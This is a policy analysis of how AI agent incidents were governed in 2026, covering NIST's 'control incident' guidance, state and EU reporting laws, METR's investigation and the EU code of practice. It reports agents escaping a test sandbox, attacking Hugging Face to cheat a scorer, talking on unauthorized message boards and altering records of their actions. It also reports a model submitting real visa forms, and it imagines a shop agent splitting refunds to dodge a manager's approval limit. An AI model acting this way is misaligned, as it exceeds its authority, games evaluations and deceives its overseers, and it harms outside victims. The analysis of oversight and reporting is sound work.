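| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organizational readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analyzing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

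The advice on preparation is that developers should give an agent access only to what its task needs, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and watch for ways it could copy its own model. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. Finally, developers should work with independent auditors and evaluators and open a channel for third parties to report incidents, both of which would bring in knowledge from outside the company.

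Many of these measures match what the filings recommended, but that is weak evidence that the filings influenced them. Limiting access to what the task needs is an old cybersecurity principle, and it had already appeared in the January request.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance tells developers to coordinate with the people affected, but because it is voluntary, a company whose network an agent has entered cannot use it to make the developer explain what happened.

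### One idea from January to October

A federal statute and NIST's incident guide both define a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policies. Suppose the furniture shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $200 and requires a manager's approval for anything larger. A customer is owed $600, so the agent sends three refunds of $200. Nobody has broken in, and the agent has used its own login for something the login permits. The part of the definition about security policies might cover this, but a security team looking for an intruder would not find one.

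According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing definitions do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also warned in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that an agent can depart from its authorized purpose even when its credentials are valid.

The October guidance has a separate category for such cases. In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator has explicitly or implicitly set to define the task or keep humans in control. A "near-miss" stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance distinguishes a control incident, which has an AI system as its source, from a cybersecurity incident, which has a computer system or data as its target. One event can be both,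 as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to.

The shop's three refunds would be a control incident if they were significant enough, because the agent got around the approval rule. The original mistake about the lamp probably would not be one, since the agent misjudged a date but did not evade a limit. It would also not be a control incident if the agent obeyed instructions that a customer had hidden in a message, because the guidance counts actions directed by an attacker as instructed. The threat that filers ranked first therefore falls outside the new category.

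The case for influence is that two leading developers criticized a definition, and seven months later NIST published a category that it explained by contrast with that definition. But NIST had several other reasons to create this category. The January request had listed the risk from models that nobody had tampered with before any company filed. NIST also had instructions from the Action Plan to work on incidents. Between the filings and the guidance, developers disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, which might have pushed officials toward such a category even without the filings.

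Officials seem to have built largely on their own earlier work. The October definition of an agent repeats the January request almost word for word, and the contrast between source and target resembles the one between subject and object in the May slides. The test also changed from the slides, which, like the complaint from Anthropic and Microsoft, were about harm. A control incident requires only that an agent compromise a limit, whether or not anyone outside is affected.

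The documents therefore show the order of events, but not whether the filings influenced what followed. The filings may have confirmed what CAISI's staff already suspected, or persuaded colleagues who doubted it. A published reply explaining which proposals NIST had adopted, and why, would have settled the question.

If the companies did influence the definition, the public does not seem to have lost by it. The category makes more events count as incidents. It includes cases where an agent exploits a weakness that a person left by mistake, so a developer cannot exclude an event by blaming its own staff. The official summaries are less consistent. NSA (2026) described control incidents in its press release as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer who read only the release might conclude that an event did not count if an agent defeated the company's internal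 controls but affected nothing outside the company.

### The preference for voluntary guidance

Wallsten and Lam found that trade associations, including TechNet, BSA and the Consumer Technology Association, wanted guidance to be voluntary, risk-based and not too prescriptive. The Consumer Technology Association forecast $450 billion to $650 billion in annual revenue by 2030. TechNet argued for a "collaborative, iterative approach" that would let the country capture the technology's benefits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

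The October guidance is voluntary, as they wished. That does not show regulatory capture, because NIST had never offered anything else. The January request referred to guidelines and best practices, and NIST has no general power to compel AI companies. Their preference for voluntary rules would matter more in Congress, which can make rules binding. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued in its filing that federal policy as a whole should follow a risk-based approach consistent with NIST's frameworks. A company can thus help write voluntary guidance and later cite it as a reason not to legislate.

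Voluntary guidance can also gain force without a new law. Wallsten and Lam expect courts to treat a NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to write it into their terms. Something similar happened with the anesthesiologists' monitoring standards. Companies that lobby for voluntary guidance may end up with something close to a requirement, so they have good reason to care about its details.

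### Vendors and agent identity

Many filers wanted every agent to have its own identity, with credentials that others can verify and permissions for particular tasks only. If the shop's agent works through an employee's login, the log records the refunds as the employee's. If the agent had its own identity, the shop could see which actions were the agent's and cut off its access without locking out anyone else.

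Several respondents sell products of the kind they recommended. Okta, which manages logins for companies, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming system for agents anchored in domain names. The small HAI.AI project proposed its own method for signing messages between agents. The advice may still be right, since a company that sells security products can correctly identify a security problem, but its opinion on which product to buy deserves much less weight.

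Wallsten and Lam argue that the market currently makes capture hard. The filers include model developers, cloud platforms, identity vendors and makers of monitoring tools, and no single firm is strong enough for its preferences to define the framework. Wallsten and Lam see more danger in the standard itself, because every other company would have to build to whichever identity design NIST chose, giving its designer a lasting advantage. Only one filer, the app developers' association ACT, raised competition directly. It warned that guidance written with the largest companies' computing capacity in mind could lock out small ones.

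Their argument about fragmentation is a good answer to worries about capture by a single firm, but a weaker one to worries about capture by an industry. Stigler was concerned with whole industries, and fierce competitors can still want the same lenient rule. The argument also doesn't apply well to the October guidance. The January request concerned everyone who builds or uses agents, while the October text is mostly for organizations that train or test the most capable ones, and few companies train them.

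So far NIST has avoided the choice that worries Wallsten and Lam, since none of the ten practices is about identity. If it later chooses an identity design, it could reduce the risk by requiring only that different vendors' systems work together. It could also ask filers with no identity product to sell, such as the Princeton researchers, to test the candidate designs.

On November 9 NIST (2026) published another draft for comment, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that focuses on agents. Comments are open until December 18. A researcher who knows of an attack that fits none of the categories can point to the exact gap, as the critics of the export rule did.

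### The science advisers' report

The White House's AI task force decided on October 15 to ask a much smaller group, the president's science advisers, for a report on the risks of AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The report will cover threats to computer networks and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

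Presidents usually get such reports from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of people from outside government, typically scientists and company executives. The president appoints and can replace them. Like the FDA's committees, the council is subject to the 1972 Act on advisory committees, so critics could challenge an unbalanced membership in court, as they did with the vaccine committee.

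Membership matters more here than in CAISI's consultation, because an adviser helps write the report itself, while a company that files a comment is one of many commenters and anyone can read what it wrote. Executives whose companies build agents would know a great deal about "model control and accountability", but they would also be judging their own conduct. The White House could apply rules like the FDA's on disclosure and conflicts of interest to whoever drafts that part of the report.

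The officials who might check the advisers' work are in a weaker position than they were in the spring. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House has had CAISI officials report informally to one of its offices, which has raised concerns about the center's independence. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA in the task force, although CISA helped write the October guidance.

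## Reports of AI agents out of control in 2026, and who had to be told

While NIST was working on its guidance, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their agents had broken into outside systems or acted without instructions. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that the disclosures often came weeks or months after the incidents, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The companies mostly decided whom to tell and when, because existing reporting laws did not clearly apply.

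### Three incidents and when people learned of them

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and confined them to an environment without internet access. Agents built on the models got out, and between July 11 and 13 they attacked Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had carried it out. The public learned whose agent it was five days later, when OpenAI said that agents built on two of its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

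Axios reported in 2026 that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has since said that, from May onwards, agents were using unauthorized message boards to communicate during training. A regulator would have wanted to hear about near misses like these, but no rule clearly required OpenAI to report them.

In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. The dates suggest that the company took about two months to notice the breach. OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary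 findings before finishing its internal investigation.

In the third case, Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

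Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay. Almost all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened it by a few days at most. Better monitoring could have shortened it by two months.

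### What the law required in the United States

According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), no federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behavior by their models. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, but most known attacks by AI agents exposed none.

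Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and the EU's AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
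| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |

California also requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess certain severe risks, and it can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

The three state laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories, and Arnold and Llerena tested this definition against the Hugging Face breach. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial harm.

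The fourth category requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception, so the incident arguably meets the condition about testing. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. An outside investigation later found that some had altered parts of the records of those actions, which strengthens the case for deception, although they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. The condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet, because the breach did little damage and fell far short of mass casualties.

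California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. Their reading of the law is reasonable, but it shows a flaw in the definition. The evidence of deception came out six weeks after the breach, while SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting duty should produce such information rather than depend on someone already having it.

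The New York and Illinois laws would probably not have required a report either, since a shorter deadline doesn't matter when the event falls outside the definition. The Medicare breach and the visa applications would most likely fall outside it too, because nobody was hurt and the public accounts do not describe the agents deceiving their developers.

Even a legally required report might have given officials little information. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, and that some restrict what states may share from companies' assessments of models they use internally.

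### The dispute over a "serious incident" in Europe

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, about the Hugging Face breach. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The office's response went further than anything the state laws had produced, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

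The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this breach but that companies may not have to report future ones. Whether the reporting duty applied depends largely on how much weight the Commission's reading carries and on details such as whether damage to a company's computer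 systems counts as serious harm to property.

A company that doubts it has to report an incident can also argue about how much it has to say. The Commission has tried to make companies less reluctant by making clear in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

A separate part of the Act covers incidents involving AI systems rather than the underlying models. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticizes the Commission's draft guidance on that part for assuming that one system fails once and causes one harm. The Hugging Face breach did not fit this assumption because hundreds of agents took part.

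### METR's investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of the breach. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the records.

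On their first visit, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more material, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

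METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could cheat it, rather than to get the answers to their test, as early accounts had said. The test's makers had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Some agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but took part anyway.

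Rule-makers need this kind of detail. Anthropic's model also turned to the real visa form after the practice one failed to load, and the furniture shop's agent made up a date after its database lookups failed. According to Axios, OpenAI's own investigation found that agents in training increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the intended tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. A rule about what an agent must do when its intended route fails could apply to all of these cases.

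The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI had agreed to seven questions, and they left out the effectiveness of its safeguards, its plans to fix them, how the behavior had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigation also did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. There were so many records that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A small share of the agents' communication and activity was missing.

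The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and could question staff, but they could not run the main model, which the company had deactivated and encrypted. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out on August 26, the same day as theirs, and did not check its claims. So nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the finding about training rewards, though the company hired advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

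OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says it noted every removal that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing judgments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time.

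The commenter is right about the incentive, but the report contains much that OpenAI would have had reason to play down, including the scale of the attack and the altered records. It is more like the Cyber Safety Review Board's Microsoft inquiry than a company's own account, except that OpenAI could edit the text. METR could publish its doubts, but it could not have insisted on seeing anything, and OpenAI decided which questions to answer.

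### The White House demand and the November advice

Shortly after Anthropic's disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Stan quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force is a group of advisers and did not cite a law that would make the demand binding. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits, but the accord isn't binding either.

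The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also put its vice chair, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. By November 12 he was describing progress on national standards for these reports, but the administration has not yet published them, so developers still do not know exactly what to report, to which office, or how soon. The closest they have to an answer is the voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like the control incidents defined in that guidance.

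In November the task force also considered limiting liability, but accounts differ on who would benefit. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on the website of Emergent, which sells AI software for building apps, reports that the task force advised agencies to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months if they disclose critical incidents. Reuters, relying on a statement from the administration, reports that members discussed protection for critical infrastructure providers that disclose vulnerabilities and attacks. It treats reporting by AI developers as a separate topic and mentions no protection for them.

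Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a December 7 memo tells agencies to spend a year encouraging companies to share information about the cyber threats they face, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies are also to review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report.

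The memo applies to industry in general, so it is broader than the discussion Reuters described. Emergent was right about the 12 months. The memo clearly covers a bank or power company that reports an attack, and presumably an AI developer that reports being attacked by hackers. None of these accounts makes clear whether a developer would get the same protection for reporting that its own agent attacked someone else, so OpenAI and Anthropic would be unwise to assume it for now.

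Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' concern that without CISA the task force could also struggle to work with infrastructure operators, which the memo does cover.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Among other changes to the state and EU rules, the GovAI brief proposes that companies also be required to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The second requirement is easy to defend, because the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both happened during testing. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about unreleased models, which may be more capable than public ones and run with fewer safeguards.

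A duty to report near misses would be harder to write. The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach show why officials would want one, but companies would have even more discretion in deciding what counts as a near miss than device makers have in deciding whether a malfunction was dangerous. Officials could also receive more reports than they can handle, as the FDA's reviewers did. A list of specific events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, would leave less room for argument. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators change which events must be reported as they learn which ones matter, and would accept periodic reports on less urgent events.

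GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on what data developers must keep. Hugging Face could tell that an agent had attacked it, but the public didn't learn whose agent it was until OpenAI said so. Preserving data is probably the cheapest of the seven proposals, and the others depend on it because investigators can't read deleted logs, as the Cyber Safety Review Board found at Microsoft.

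The brief would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR showed that outsiders can learn a lot in a few weeks, but its experience also suggests that the law would have to settle who chooses the investigator, who can limit the questions and who can edit the result. If the developer controls all three, a mandatory investigation could be worse than a voluntary one, because it would look more official. The NTSB avoids this problem by using its own staff and subpoena power.

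Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, regulators would follow up, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. This would address a weakness in many aviation and medical reporting channels, where a report can arrive in time but nobody has to act on it. Competitors may resist sharing details, and some details could help attackers, so regulators might have to write the shared version themselves. The last recommendation is to test safe harbors for companies that report early and candidly.

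### Reports from people outside the companies

All these proposals depend on developers noticing their own incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026), who work with the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue for independent reporting. They wrote in response to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that an agent's risk depends more on how freely it acts, which tools it has and where people use it.

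The furniture shop did not train the model behind its returns agent, so the RAISE Act would not require it to report hundreds of wrongly refused refunds. If anyone could download and run the model, its developer might never see the failures. Matias and Zhang therefore want every company that supplies or deploys an agent to have reporting duties. They also want the state to make reporting cheaper and set strong standards on conflicts of interest, because they think the Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

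The Hugging Face case is the best evidence for their position, since the victim detected the attack and told the public before the developer did. Independent researchers and government testers have also uncovered cases. Outsiders may be especially useful if, as Matias and Zhang argue, training rewards some models for misleading testers and investigators. METR has found altered records, which makes this more than a theoretical worry.

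Most outsiders lack the logs and security staff that Hugging Face had, though, so officials can use their reports to decide where to look but will seldom learn from them why the failure happened. In 2024 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and found only two organizations collecting reports about AI from citizens. New York could start collecting reports from citizens without waiting for a better definition of a critical safety incident.

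### Should companies get a safe harbor?

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use the same report to show what the company knew and when. So the company's lawyers have good reason to delay the report or remove the useful parts. Voluntary disclosure can also bring trouble. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face breach in the same week that the company published its technical report. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, proposed safe harbors for this reason.

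The main objection is that a safe harbor could weaken one of the few pressures on developers. The Trump administration has chosen legal liability over new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Experts doubt that current US law covers agents that act on their own. The main federal hacking law, for example, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. A safe harbor that kept the developer's report out of evidence might end a victim's already uncertain claim.

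The same uncertainty weakens the case for protection, since a company that is unlikely to lose in court has less to fear from reporting. But companies respond to their lawyers' worries, including investigations, bad publicity and laws that courts have not yet interpreted. Neither side has much evidence from AI. The best evidence comes from aviation, where pilots report their own mistakes to NASA under a limited promise from the FAA not to penalize them.

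The exceptions to that promise suggest how to limit the damage. An AI version could protect the report but not the underlying facts, so that a victim could still sue using its own logs. It could apply only to companies that report within days and tell the people affected, which OpenAI did not do in Australia. IAPS would add penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Wei and Heim similarly suggest separate systems for learning and for holding companies responsible.

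A memo to federal agencies can change how they use their own powers, but it does not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits, so companies would probably need an act of Congress before they felt safe reporting. Another option is to make reporting less risky for companies instead of granting them immunity. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, and send only a simple notice while they are still containing an incident.

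Like the pilots' waiver, a safe harbor for companies would also leave employees unprotected from their employer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection as separate gaps in British policy.

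## Outside experts as drafters: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Office could question OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach because the AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act sets out these duties in a few broad sentences, without specifying what tests to run or who should run them. In 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 independent experts to write a code of practice with the missing detail. These experts drafted the text themselves, unlike an FDA committee, which advises on a decision that agency staff then write up.

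### What signing the code does

A company that follows the code can use it as evidence that it is meeting its duties. The code is voluntary and creates no new obligations, according to a guide by the law firm Paul Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but it has to find its own methods and show that they work equally well. Nemitz, a retired Commission director, and Oueslati, who works at the AI policy group The Future Society, expect that to take much more effort (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

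The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### How the experts wrote it

Drafting began in September 2024 in four working groups, with the 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). They missed a May deadline and delivered the final text on July 10, 2025, three weeks before the duties began.

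In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission credits input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in *Coded for Privileged Access* that more than 1,000 expressed interest but the AI Office approved nearly 400 organizations.

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants attended crowded online meetings, for which they submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. During the meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the group that this could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed"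 model developers.

Separate workshops for providers are defensible, because providers know which tests are feasible and would say little about their models' weaknesses in front of several hundred other participants. But Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said those participants never received the promised minutes. Without the minutes, an independent researcher could not correct a provider who told the chairs that a test was impossible.

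### Evaluation by outsiders

The second draft would have required outside experts to assess some models before release. It would also have given them "white-box" access, which lets testers examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Several providers objected in a confidential joint paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which does not name them. Google Germany's entries in the Bundestag's lobby register, including *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), show that the paper went to the German digital ministry on February 25, 2025, shortly before the third draft. The providers wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only when a company both lacked the expertise to assess its model itself and could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. They called the access rules a "red line" and wanted outsiders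 to use models only through an ordinary software connection. They also wanted to stop assessors from publishing results on their own.

The security argument has some force, since each outsider with deep access gives thieves another possible way in. But a tester with only ordinary access would see little of what METR saw at OpenAI, such as the agents' written reasoning.

The third draft kept outside assessment but exempted models that a company could show to be sufficiently safe. The final text requires qualified independent evaluators to test the most powerful models, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the code's process, or if the company searches properly and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.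 After release, it must give some outside evaluators free access for research. It may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow conditions such as leaving users' private data alone.

The providers therefore lost most of this argument. The final text gives outside testers more protection than the security researchers had in the Wassenaar case. However, the company still chooses who evaluates its model before release and makes the initial decision on whether an exemption applies. The AI Office would have to discover any wrong decision.

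Providers also failed to remove the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk, which they had argued companies should be free to decide themselves. The final code requires them to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. It also asks them to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by not retaliating against staff who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. Unlike a pilot's waiver, this addresses retaliation by the employer, but it is only a commitment the employer makes.

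### Fundamental rights

Providers got more of what they wanted on discrimination. The second draft required them to assess a list of systemic risks and made it optional to assess a list of "additional risks for consideration". Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the mandatory list. The joint paper asked the chairs to remove it, arguing that discrimination is not specific to a model's most powerful capabilities, depends heavily on how someone deploys the model, and is hard to measure before deployment. The third draft moved it to the optional list.

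Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas and colleagues called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed. They insisted that risks to fundamental rights and democracy were systemic risks that the largest providers had to assess.

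The Act's definition of systemic risk partly supported each side. It describes such a risk as specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", as the companies stressed, but it also includes effects on fundamental rights, as the negotiators did. Legislators had left the question open, so unelected experts had to settle it.

The final text is a compromise. Every provider of a powerful model must assess four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A provider must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on AI, welcomed the final text as a first level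 of protection but worried about how it would work in practice.

The companies were right that much discrimination arises in deployment, as when an employer uses a model to rank job applicants. The Act has separate duties for such uses, but the requirement for some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights does not apply until December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

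### The charge of privileged access

In an investigation published in April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl argued that companies had used better access to obtain a weaker code. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited to the provider workshops. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible. Many of these groups had just one or two people following the whole process.

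The Commission had also hired three outside organizations to help run the drafting. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. The second, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several large model providers. The third, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Microsoft and Meta among its paying members. Insiders said these consultants mostly organized meetings but also reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

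Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". His claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops. The accusation returned in June, when Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission was meeting leading American companies individually and had shown the latest text only to them.

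The evidence of unequal access is strong, but the evidence that it changed the text is mixed. Corporate Europe Observatory found identical wording on discrimination in papers from Google and Microsoft, and the third draft made the change the companies had asked for. The joint paper probably explains the identical wording. According to that paper, the chairs had already asked in their feedback form whether discrimination should stay on the list, so the idea may not have started with the companies. On copyright, the third draft replaced several firm duties with "reasonable efforts", as providers had wanted. On outside evaluation, the companies had the same access and a declared red line, but they largely failed to get what they wanted.

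Whether this meets Wei and colleagues' definition of capture depends on whether the public interest required a mandatory check for discrimination, which the two sides disagreed about. The missing minutes are a clearer fault, which the AI Office could have corrected without taking a side.

### Who signed

The companies' strongest influence over the code came from their ability to refuse to sign it. One civil society participant thought the code would be "a joke" if providers refused, and expected the drafters to concede enough to prevent that. Nemitz and Oueslati similarly complained that some officials had encouraged companies to threaten refusal by making signatures the measure of success.

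Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Google signed with reservations about Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign, having announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the text was final.

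The Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the code that August, but it is less clear who must answer for mistakes in it. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to excuse some providers from recording energy use that the Act requires them to record. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole, not amend it. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked for an explanation. Under notice and comment, an agency has to defend its own rule, but here the drafters had finished their work and the Commission said it could not change the code.

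### The scientific panel

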